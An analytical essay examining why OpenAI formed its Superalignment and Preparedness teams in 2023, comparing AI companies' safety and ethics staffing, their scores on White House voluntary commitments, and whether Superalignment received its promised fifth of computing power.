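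Leike had also become more optimistic. He put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier, partly because language models already knew a lot about what people care about, and partly because training on human feedback had worked much better than he expected when he first tried it. So OpenAI had a reason to spend more on the plan in 2023 that had nothing to do with politicians, though Leike gave both figures after the announcement, while he was recruiting.

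OpenAI built the Superalignment team around its existing alignment researchers. It credited the July announcement partly to "others from the Superalignment team", so the team had members before the public heard of it.

Sutskever's interest in safety also predated 2023. Jacob Hilton reported in August 2022 that Sutskever was spending half his time on it. The journalist Karen Hao gives the same share for him by the summer of 2023 in her book *Empire of AI*, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, and writes that he had previously spent most of his time making models more capable. If both are right, the publicity in between did not change how Sutskever divided his time, though it may have changed what he could ask the company for.

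Hao's account of Sutskever's motives also has little to do with regulation. Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, and another person told her that Sutskever believed AGI was imminent. That summer Sutskever told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI. He expected governments to want the technology badly enough that the scientists would need protection. Someone with this worry might well have wanted an alignment team regardless of what the Senate was doing.

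### When OpenAI settled on a fifth of its computing power

The promise of computing power is harder to date. OpenAI told the British government in October 2023 that the promise covered computing power it had secured by June. The White House meeting, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement had all happened by the end of May, so if executives decided in June how much to promise, outside pressure had time to influence them.

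But OpenAI could have decided to share out its chips before the date when it stopped counting them. Executives could have agreed in March on a one-fifth share and applied it to whatever chips the company had by the time of the announcement. June would then be the cutoff only because it was the last full month before 5 July.

According to Leike, the research strategy came first. He told Filan that OpenAI made its promise because his group had concluded that it should find ways to turn computing power into progress on alignment, which would take a lot of computing power. He did not say when the group reached that conclusion. He also said it still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use the chips wisely, and he told Wiblin that none of its methods was really ready to run at scale.

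So OpenAI promised the computing power before the team had experiments that needed it. A company might do this to impress outsiders, who notice a large round number and don't ask when the research will need it. But an early promise also helps researchers, who have little reason to design methods that need a lot of computing power if they may never get it. Leike described the promise this way, as an assurance that the strategy could work.

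OpenAI may never have decided when to deliver the computing power. One of Fortune's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it in the fourth. If that is right, anyone who credits outside pressure has to explain why OpenAI announced a figure in July, but not a separate decision about delivery, because OpenAI never made one.

### What OpenAI may have known about the White House commitments

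The voluntary commitments came out 16 days after the Superalignment announcement, so they could have influenced it only if OpenAI already knew roughly what they would contain. Officials had met Altman almost nine weeks before the announcement. By 21 July the administration had also discussed the commitments with 20 other governments, which must have taken some time, so the companies had probably seen a draft by early July.

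A draft would still explain only part of what OpenAI announced, since even the final text contained no request for work on superintelligence or for a share of computing power.

OpenAI also did not use the announcement to seek credit from officials. It wrote that managing the risks would require "new institutions for governance", but mentioned no government, law or commitment. In October, by contrast, it opened the Preparedness announcement with its promises to the White House. A company that creates a team to please officials would normally point out the team to them. OpenAI may have had to keep quiet about private talks in early July, but it could have mentioned the Senate hearing or Altman's proposal for a licensing agency.

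Leike told Wiblin that "we will have regulation of frontier AI technology" and that it was good the world was now paying attention. His remarks show what he expected once the team existed, but he did not give regulation or the world's attention as a reason for creating it.

### Did the extinction statement oblige OpenAI to act?

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, with Altman's and Sutskever's signatures, 36 days before OpenAI announced Superalignment. Signing the statement did not commit OpenAI to any action, but it might still have forced the company to act, because Altman would have looked hypocritical otherwise.

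If signing the extinction statement pressured OpenAI to announce a new safety team by July, it should have put the same pressure on Hassabis and Amodei, who also signed. Amodei's company, Anthropic, published its main safety policy almost four months after the statement, and Google DeepMind took nearly a year to publish its own. All three companies already had safety researchers they could point to, so that does not explain the difference. Signing evidently did not oblige a company to have a new policy or team ready by July.

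Thirty-six days is also very little time to invent a research programme, though it is enough to choose a figure and write an announcement. In July, OpenAI warned of "human extinction" in its own words but did not refer to the statement.

Plans for a safety team may instead have made signing the extinction statement less awkward for Altman and Sutskever. If they already expected to announce a large alignment project, they would soon have an answer for anyone who asked what OpenAI was doing about the danger.

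### Pressure from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders also faced unhappy employees. According to The Atlantic, the release of GPT-4 frustrated the alignment team, where a growing number of people feared that more advanced models could threaten humanity's existence. As Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, encouraged more commercialisation, Sutskever became more worried about whether the company was keeping to its mission.

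Sutskever's distrust of Altman began shortly before ChatGPT's release. He testified in 2026 that he had considered acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the board did so in November 2023, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying".

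The promise of computing power might therefore have been an attempt to keep Sutskever, Leike and their colleagues content. This is only a guess from the circumstances, and it may be wrong, because Sutskever's complaint was largely about honesty and Altman may not have known how serious it was. But if it is right, employees' fear of AI led to the promise, regardless of what Altman believed or what politicians were asking for.

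### Preparedness

Judging by the dates, outside pressure could much more easily have influenced Preparedness. According to Carter, in *ChatGPT Creator Forms Team to Tackle AI’s “Catastrophic Risks”*, the LinkedIn profile of its head, Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that he had joined OpenAI full-time six months before OpenAI announced the team. That puts his arrival around the end of April 2023, after the pause letter but probably just before the White House meeting.

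Mądry's arrival helps to date the Preparedness team only if OpenAI hired him to run it. Professors usually arrange leave well in advance, so if the company recruited him to work on catastrophic risk, it had thought of something like Preparedness before any senator questioned Altman. But he was known for research on making machine learning reliable, which could have suited him to several jobs at OpenAI, and the company may have chosen him to lead the team only in the autumn.

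Several signs point to a later start. In July Leike described evaluating dangerous capabilities as the governance team's work and mentioned no plan for a separate team, though he may not have been free to. When OpenAI announced Preparedness, it was advertising two jobs, one for a research engineer and one for a researcher on national security threats. It told the British government that it was still setting the team up. It had also not settled on a name for the team's main policy, which The Decoder reported at the launch as a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". By December OpenAI was calling it the Preparedness Framework and had yet to finish it.

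OpenAI evidently announced the team while still putting it together. The British summit, six days later, is the obvious reason for the hurry.

Mądry gave the company's own account of the team's purpose on 6 December, in a statement to a Senate forum on AI. According to Mądry, OpenAI wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios of catastrophe with measurements and with predictions based on data. The team would:

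- test models for dangerous abilities and forecast how these would develop, so that protections could be ready in time;
- keep looking for dangers that nobody had yet thought to track;
- write regular reports that recommended changes to OpenAI's plans.

OpenAI would also set thresholds that triggered changes in how it secured, developed and released its models, and a group from across the company would advise on safety decisions.

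Such thresholds are central to responsible capability scaling, which Britain had asked for that September. The forecasting and the search for unknown dangers went further than the White House commitments, which mainly covered testing. Mądry said OpenAI's understanding of safety came largely from releasing increasingly powerful models and seeing what went wrong. OpenAI had told the British government it would also use lessons from the safety board's review of GPT-4.

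So some of the team's methods came from OpenAI's own experience, and the tests of GPT-4 predated the White House meeting. But neither Mądry nor OpenAI said when anyone decided this work needed a separate team. Mądry was also addressing legislators, who were probably more interested in what the team would do than in whose idea it was.

### The policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as the company's models reach higher levels of dangerous ability, on 19 September 2023. It credited the general idea to ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4. By Anthropic's account, the idea came from safety researchers rather than officials.

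The timing is still consistent with outside pressure. Anthropic published the policy two months after signing the voluntary commitments and within weeks of the start of formal talks between British ministers and the leading companies. As with Superalignment, researchers may have supplied the idea while political attention affected when the company publicly adopted it. Distinguishing these influences would require knowing when ARC Evals first proposed such policies and when Anthropic began to write its own.

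Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. At the summit, Google and other companies promised to publish such frameworks. The laboratory said the framework built on its own research into evaluating dangerous capabilities and followed what the British government calls responsible capability scaling. A government seems to have influenced both the timing and the form of the policy, although the research behind it was Google DeepMind's own.

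The companies employed safety researchers long before they wrote these policies. The policies' dates therefore show when each company was willing to commit publicly to a set of rules, but they are weak evidence of when it began funding safety work.

### Which dates outside pressure can explain

| Team | Step | What is known about the date | Could outside pressure explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Idea | Research goal published in August 2022; date of the plan for a separate team unknown | Not the goal; possibly the separate team |
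| Superalignment | Resources | Most staff already at OpenAI; computing power counted up to June 2023 | Not most of the staff; possibly the computing power |
| Superalignment | Announcement | 5 July 2023 | Yes, but so could the need to recruit |
| Preparedness | Idea | Perhaps by April 2023, certainly by October | Yes, unless OpenAI hired Mądry for the job |
| Preparedness | Resources | Still recruiting in October 2023 | Yes |
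| Preparedness | Announcement | 26 October 2023 | Yes, almost certainly |

Without outside pressure, OpenAI would probably still have had a group working on how to align future models, and GPT-4 and Microsoft's money would have given the company a reason and the means to expand it. It is much less clear that OpenAI would have publicly promised the group a fifth of its computing power. Outside pressure explains that promise more plausibly than any other part of Superalignment, but unhappy staff or a confident research team could also plausibly explain it.

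OpenAI's Preparedness team depended more heavily on outside pressure. OpenAI could have kept testing its models with help from outside experts, as it had with GPT-4, without creating a new team. The date of Mądry's arrival is the strongest reason to doubt that governments prompted the team, but it is weak evidence as long as his original job is unknown.

### Records that would settle the rest

The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seems to have added little to what is known about how the teams began. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", and barred discussion of existential threats (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025, but the parts described in Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* concerned the loss of trust inside the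 company, Altman's removal and Sutskever's reasons for leaving. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The trial did show that useful private records exist. Jurors saw 2017 entries from a journal that Brockman said he had never meant to publish. If he was still keeping it in the spring of 2023, it could show what worried OpenAI's leaders when they chose the 20% figure, in words not written to impress recruits or senators. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, voted to approve that year's Microsoft contract, so the board reviewed at least some of OpenAI's largest commitments. Its minutes might show whether it discussed the promise to Superalignment.

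OpenAI's budgets would be even better evidence. Fortune reported that the company reviews its allocation of computing power every quarter, so the papers for the second and third quarters of 2023 should show whether and when it budgeted for the promise. The White House's messages to the companies and dated drafts of the voluntary commitments would show how much OpenAI knew on 5 July.

Mądry's job offer may be the most useful document for dating the plans for Preparedness. If it described a team on catastrophic risk, OpenAI had planned one before the Senate hearing and probably before the White House meeting. Otherwise, OpenAI more likely planned the team in the summer or autumn, when governments were already asking for this kind of work.

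## Whether companies under the same pressure acted alike

Many things changed at once in the first half of 2023, so dates alone cannot separate outside pressure from the other explanations. Comparing companies partly solves this problem. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all experienced the publicity about ChatGPT, and they made the same promises to the White House on the same day. If pressure had been enough to produce both extinction warnings and new safety teams, all seven should have produced both, but only OpenAI clearly did.

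| Company | Did senior leaders sign the extinction statement? | Did it create or enlarge a team for catastrophic risk in 2023? | Did it cut ethics or safety staff in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, including the chief executive | Yes: Superalignment and Preparedness | No reports of cuts |
| Anthropic | Yes, including the chief executive | Unclear: it already had safety researchers | No reports of cuts |
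| Inflection | Yes, the chief executive | Unclear: it said it was expanding its tests for weapons risks | No reports of cuts |
| Google | Yes, including the head of Google DeepMind | Unclear: it already had safety researchers | Reportedly, though Google disputed it |
| Microsoft | Yes, the chief technology and scientific officers | No sign of one | Yes, in March |
| Meta | No | No sign of one | Yes, before it moved the rest of its Responsible AI team to other groups in November |
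| Amazon | No | No sign of one | Yes, at its subsidiary Twitch |

New safety teams are hard to count because Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed people to work on catastrophic risk before 2023 and could have hired more without announcing a team.

The staff who lost their jobs mostly worked on ethics rather than safety. They dealt with harms such as biased algorithms, so a company could dismiss them and still take extinction seriously. But politicians cared about those harms too. The heading of the seventh White House commitment includes "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", so a company that wanted to please officials had good reason to keep those staff.

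### Microsoft

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement twelve weeks after the company closed its ethics and society team. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles and had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people, and on 6 March 2023 Microsoft told them it was closing the team.

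By one executive's account, Scott had a part in this. In a recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team after the reorganisation that pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider and he refused, because "the pressures remain the same". He was talking about competition, not politics, and this was before ChatGPT came out. Most of the team had therefore gone before the public attention of 2023 began, and the rest went despite it.

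Microsoft said its work on responsible AI was growing overall. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) quoted a spokesperson as saying that hundreds of employees still worked on AI ethics. The company said the final cut eliminated fewer than ten jobs, according to *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a Financial Times article reprinted by Creatori di Futuro. Most of those who left the team in October had moved to other jobs at Microsoft.

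The team's last projects also had little to do with extinction. It had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which was built on OpenAI's image generator, could copy a living artist's style so well that the results were almost impossible to tell from the originals. It suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without doing this, but the company said it had made other changes in response to the memo.

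Scott could have feared a future superintelligence and still thought that an image generator needed less scrutiny. Even so, his signature is a poor guide to how Microsoft treated employees whose job was to ask for caution. Microsoft also had less need than OpenAI for its own catastrophic-risk team, because it was selling OpenAI's models and shared a safety board with OpenAI.

### Meta

Meta confirmed on 18 November 2023, sixteen days after the British summit ended, that it had broken up its Responsible AI team, according to The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Most of the team moved to the group building generative AI, and some moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to product development and that they would keep working to prevent harm.

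Meta had begun to break up teams of this kind before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2022) reported in September that the company was disbanding its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who looked for possible harms in its products. According to Bove, Meta also began to decentralise the Responsible AI team in 2022, and TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reports that some of its members were laid off in 2023. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called 2023 the company's "Year of Efficiency". By May, Meta had announced 21,000 job cuts, including those of more than 100 people who worked on the integrity of its platforms (AdExchanger, 2023, summarising figures from CNBC).

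Meta disbanded the team and said that the work would continue, which is the opposite of ceremonial adoption. A company interested only in appearances would have kept the team. Perhaps Meta thought the team did little for its reputation, or that the savings and closer contact with engineers were worth some bad publicity.

Regulation may even have helped to end Meta's team. Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, suggested to TechTarget that Meta expected that within six to twelve months it would need legal compliance more than advice from its own ethics specialists. He was guessing, and Meta did not reply to TechTarget. But if pressure led OpenAI to create a team and Meta to dissolve one, we can't predict how a company will respond to pressure without knowing something about the company.

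Meta's silence on extinction has more than one explanation too. LeCun thought the fear was misplaced, and a public warning from Meta's executives would have strengthened the argument for rules against giving models away. His beliefs and Meta's business interests both favored silence, so the missing signatures do not show which mattered more. Not everyone at Meta agreed with him, and the Center for AI Safety lists a Meta research scientist and a director of marketing science among the signatories, though neither ran the company.

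### Amazon and Google

Nobody from Amazon had signed the extinction statement when it came out, according to CIO Dive. This is weak evidence about what Amazon's executives believed, since an executive might not have heard from the organisers or might have avoided open letters on principle.

Amazon's cuts were at Twitch, its livestreaming service. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) cited former employees who said that Twitch had closed a new team monitoring the ethics of its AI and dismissed about 15% of the staff who watched for abusive behaviour. According to the Financial Times, Twitch then made every team that worked on AI products responsible for preventing bias. Amazon was not developing its most advanced models at Twitch, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company saw catastrophic risk.

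Google's case is less certain. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had laid off some staff who oversaw AI ethics, as part of more than 12,000 job cuts at its parent, Alphabet. Google would not say how many. A spokesperson told Bove that the claims were inaccurate and that Google was still investing in these teams. Marian Croak, the head of Google's centre for responsible AI, signed the extinction statement a few weeks later.

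The layoffs affected only dozens of ethics staff across all the companies, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*.

### Old companies and new ones

At first sight, companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement were less likely to cut ethics staff. Two of those five companies cut such staff (counting Google), compared with both companies whose leaders did not sign.

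But a company's age and size explain the cuts better. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were large, established companies that were cutting thousands of jobs, and all four reportedly cut ethics staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection were young companies, and none was reported to have made such cuts. Nelson quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, as saying that the company was "continuing to grow" its alignment, policy research and trust and safety teams. The signatures make no difference within each group, since Microsoft and Meta both cut staff.

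The link between signing and keeping staff would not mean much anyway, because two of the seven companies picked at random would have about a 29% chance (4/7 × 3/6) of both having made cuts.

### How the companies scored on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford compared all 16 companies that eventually made the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the White House's own words. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, based on what it had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

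OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), against an average of 53.3%. Apple met four (13.3%), though it had joined only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspected that the commitments better suited the first group's business practices.

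The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself earned a company up to two of the 30 points, because the researchers counted the forum as a way to share information about risks. That is less than seven percentage points, so it explains only a small part of the gap.

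Two indicators directly concern safety teams. One measured whether a company gave its trust and safety team enough resources or authority to deal with risks, and the other measured whether the company advanced AI safety research.

| Company | Overall score | Empowered its trust and safety team? | Advanced safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | No | Yes, for its Preparedness Framework |
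| Anthropic | 80.0% | No | Yes, for work on supervision and interpretability |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes: the team reviews products before launch | Yes, for publishing and funding research |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | No | Yes, for safety tools |
| Amazon | 66.7% | No | Yes, for safety tools |
| Meta | 66.7% | No | Yes, for safety tools and research |
| Inflection | 36.7% | Yes: the team can block malicious users | No |

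Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering a team, while 12 earned the point for research. The research point was easy to earn by publishing papers, as Apple did, or by releasing tools for testing models. The team point required evidence of the team's power inside the company, which few companies had published. OpenAI did not earn it because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team in its documents and did not count its catastrophic risk teams as one.

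If companies had built teams mainly to satisfy the White House, more of them might have published the evidence. But the commitment was vague, and nobody had told the companies what would count.

The scores have little to do with who signed the extinction statement. Among the first seven companies, the five whose senior leaders signed average 70.0%, and the other two, Amazon and Meta, average 66.7%. Without Inflection, the signatories' average rises to 78.3%. But Inflection and Stability AI, both small companies whose chief executives signed, each scored 36.7%. Large companies that said nothing about extinction did much better than these small ones, perhaps because they had more staff to carry out the commitments and write about them.

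### What the scores leave out

The researchers scored companies only on what they had said about themselves, excluding leaks and press reports so that each company could control its own score. This was fair to the companies but left out much of the evidence about their teams. Neither Microsoft nor Meta lost points for disbanding its ethics team. The researchers also gave credit for a good practice even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the child protection point for partnering with two child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

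A company can therefore earn credit for a team that it has announced but barely funded. OpenAI received its point for safety research because of a document about Preparedness, and would have received it whatever the team's size. Its failure to deliver Superalignment's computing power did not lower its score. A company can also lose points for work it did but did not publish, since companies had promised to publish only some of this information and had good reason to keep details of their security private.

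Anthropic and Inflection received all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produced either. Without those four indicators, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77% and Inflection's from 37% to 27%.

The study has no scores from before the commitments, which is its most serious limitation for anyone interested in outside pressure. Some of the evidence it counted predates the commitments. Meta earned points for a climate partnership and a university course that it had publicised in 2022, and Salesforce earned one for a role in a child protection group that dates from at least 2019. A company that scored 70% at the end of 2024 might have scored 65% in 2022, in which case the commitments changed little, or 20%, in which case they might have changed a lot.

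An earlier review by MIT Technology Review had a similar weakness, because it too had to rely largely on what the companies told it. A year after the first commitments, the magazine asked the seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. It found more progress on testing models, marking AI-generated content and investing in safety research than on sharing information or reporting publicly.

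### Did some companies face more pressure than others?

The seven companies did not face equal pressure, so pressure could still explain these differences. OpenAI had made ChatGPT, and its chief executive testified before the Senate. Meta was defending its freedom to give models away. Amazon received much less attention.

This reply could explain any outcome after the fact unless exposure to pressure is measured independently of what the companies later did. The guest list for the White House meeting of 4 May 2023 is a rough measure that predates the extinction statement, the commitments and both of OpenAI's new teams.

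| | At the May meeting: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Not at the meeting: Amazon, Inflection, Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders signed the extinction statement | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Helped found the Frontier Model Forum | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Average score on the commitments | 78.3% | 56.7% |
| Reportedly cut ethics staff in 2023 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

The companies that officials singled out later warned about extinction, formed an industry body and published more evidence that they were keeping their promises, which fits the exposure argument quite well. The exception is Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, who signed the extinction warning without having been at the meeting. He had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, so he had heard these fears long before ChatGPT.

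The guest list also measures other things. The White House presumably chose these four companies because they were ahead in AI or had invested the most in it. Such companies also see new capabilities first, have more money for safety work and attract researchers who worry about powerful AI. Any of these factors could have produced the same table.

The four companies at the meeting also differed from one another. Anthropic's Amodei was at least as publicly worried as OpenAI's Altman, but Anthropic made fewer headlines. If belief determined which companies created new safety teams in 2023, Anthropic should have been as likely to create one as OpenAI. OpenAI is the clear case of a company that did, which seems to favour public exposure over belief as the explanation.

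But counting new teams biases the comparison towards pressure as the explanation. A company whose founders were worried from the beginning would have hired safety researchers early and had less reason to create a team in 2023. A fair comparison needs to measure how much safety work each company did, which would reflect belief, and how much that work grew after ChatGPT, which would reflect pressure. The public record for these seven companies is too incomplete to provide both figures.

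### Why seven companies are too few

Separating the effects of exposure and belief would require several exposed companies with worried leaders, several with unworried leaders, and several of each kind among companies that got little attention. OpenAI was plainly exposed, and its leaders were plainly worried. Inflection's leaders were worried, but the company was less exposed. Amazon got less attention, and its leaders' beliefs are unknown. Meta comes closest to an exposed company with unworried leaders, but its business interests matched LeCun's opinions. With only about one company of each kind, anything peculiar to that company could be mistaken for an effect of belief or exposure.

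The comparison is weakest for new safety teams, because OpenAI is the only clear case, and anything that set it apart in 2023 could explain its new team equally well. It had the most famous product and the chief executive who testified, which may have exposed it to more outside pressure. But it also had Microsoft's new investment and a chief scientist who had recently turned to alignment.

The seven companies are not really separate cases either. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used its models. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and Suleyman came from DeepMind, so the leaders' fears partly had a common origin. The companies also watched one another and belonged to some of the same organisations. When two of them acted alike, one may have copied the other, or their leaders may have picked up the same idea in the same place.

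Still, the comparison rules out the simplest version of the pressure explanation, that any leading AI company facing the publicity and politics of 2023 would have warned about extinction and created a safety team. Meta and Amazon made the same promises to the White House and apparently did neither. But pressure could have worked only on companies at the centre of attention, or only on those whose leaders or staff were already worried. Annual counts of safety researchers at each company from 2021 onwards would test these possibilities better than another score of what the companies have published, because they would show whose safety work grew after ChatGPT and whose was already growing.

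## Whether the teams got what was promised, and whether they lasted

In 2023 all the leading AI companies came under outside pressure, but only OpenAI clearly responded by creating new teams for catastrophic risk. What OpenAI did with those teams after announcing them is further evidence of why it wanted them.

Superalignment is the easier of the two teams to check, because OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the summer of 2023.

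### What Superalignment received

Superalignment lasted ten months. Sutskever left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned on 17 May. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The team had started with about 20 people, and Leike had expected perhaps 30 by the end of 2023, so OpenAI came fairly close to providing the staff he wanted.

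Superalignment did much worse on computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it received far less than the promised fifth through the company's ordinary budget. Researchers who needed more chips between the quarterly budget reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. Murati had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. She may have had good reasons for refusing particular requests, but it would have been hard to predict from her signature how much computing power the team would get.

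Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. People whose team has just closed may exaggerate how badly their employer treated it. But all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%, and Leike wrote under his own name that it had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

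The team did publish some research in December 2023. In its experiments, a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people trying to control a machine cleverer than themselves. One source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post, thanking him and saying the company had to "keep elevating our safety work" as its models became more powerful. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and strong security, and argued that experience with real systems would help them work out how to proceed. They did not address his complaint about computing power. The approach to safety they described was closer to Preparedness's work than to Superalignment's.

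### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and rehired him within days. Sutskever, who sat on the board, had voted to fire Altman and told him the news. He said he regretted it, left the board and never returned to work. The sources thought he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source, however, said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

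The disagreement over when the shortage began matters because ceremonial adoption should have produced one from the start. If OpenAI made the promise only to impress outsiders, it had no reason to supply the chips even in August 2023. A shortage that began in the winter would suggest that OpenAI had meant to keep the promise, or that Sutskever could make it do so, until he fell out with Sam Altman, the chief executive.

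Both accounts could be partly right. The team might have had too little in the autumn and much less afterwards, which would fit with the sources, who agree that it never got near a fifth. An early shortage also has an innocent explanation, since Leike had said in summer 2023 that none of the team's methods was really ready to run at scale. Refusals in spring 2024 are harder to explain this way, because by then researchers were asking for chips they thought they could use.

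If most of Kahn's sources are right, things got worse for the team because Sutskever lost standing inside OpenAI. That would mean its funding had depended on a powerful person who believed in its work, which fits neither the theory that pressure explains everything nor the theory that the whole leadership shared his convictions. Falling political pressure does not explain the decline, because Biden's executive order was less than three weeks old and the British summit had just ended when the board dismissed Altman.

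### How much a fifth would have been

OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the computing power over four years, and the possible readings differ greatly. The table shows the share of the company's total that alignment research would have received each year if that total had started at 100 units and tripled every year. It counts chips on order in 2023 as already running.

| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
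|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock throughout | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI had (not what it wrote) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Over the four years, the company would have 4,000 units. Alignment would get 20 of them, or 0.5%, under the first reading and 80, or 2%, under the second. Someone who heard "20%" and assumed that OpenAI would always use a fifth of its computing power for alignment would have expected 800.

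Tripling is close to what happened. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

On the least generous readings of its promise, OpenAI might have been on schedule when it closed the team. At 5% a year, it would have owed the researchers a little over 4% of the 2023 stock after ten months, and a team that received 4% could truthfully say it got nothing close to 20%. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the chips in the fourth year, it owed the team hardly anything by May 2024. But in that case it could have told the researchers, who could have planned their experiments around the schedule.

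The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI promised the computing power to the effort to control superintelligence, which researchers on other teams could continue. OpenAI could therefore still say it was keeping the promise, and outsiders would have no good way to check. To make such promises easier to test, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every job it runs, and publish how much computing power went to making models more capable and how much to other work. They think stronger auditing could keep the error in these figures to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

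Anthropic has published one such figure. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems took about 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported Anthropic's caution that the safety share does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

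Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20% because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI's promise applied to its 2023 stock. By that July, the start of the promise's fourth year, even the full 20% would have been only 0.7% of the total in the example. Anthropic's figure leaves out the chips that serve its customers. If research took only a quarter of the company's computing power, safety would still have received 1.5% of the total, about twice OpenAI's 0.7%.

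Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety, so its figure also needs outside checking. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor such numbers, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### What became of OpenAI's teams

Closing the Superalignment team did not necessarily end its work. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its main research organisation, and several safety experts told The Information that this might be an improvement, because keeping them apart could create an "us-versus-them dynamic" with the people who built the models. The Information also saw good reason for scepticism, partly because the new structure seemed to give Altman more power. A new safety committee consisted of Altman and three other members of the eight-person board.

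Many of OpenAI's safety researchers did not stay. According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and that only about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, though he also said that some of those who stayed were doing similar work on other teams. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and the statement Goldman quoted did not dispute his figures. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and made his count after leaving, but Goldman named eight researchers who had left, besides Leike and Sutskever.

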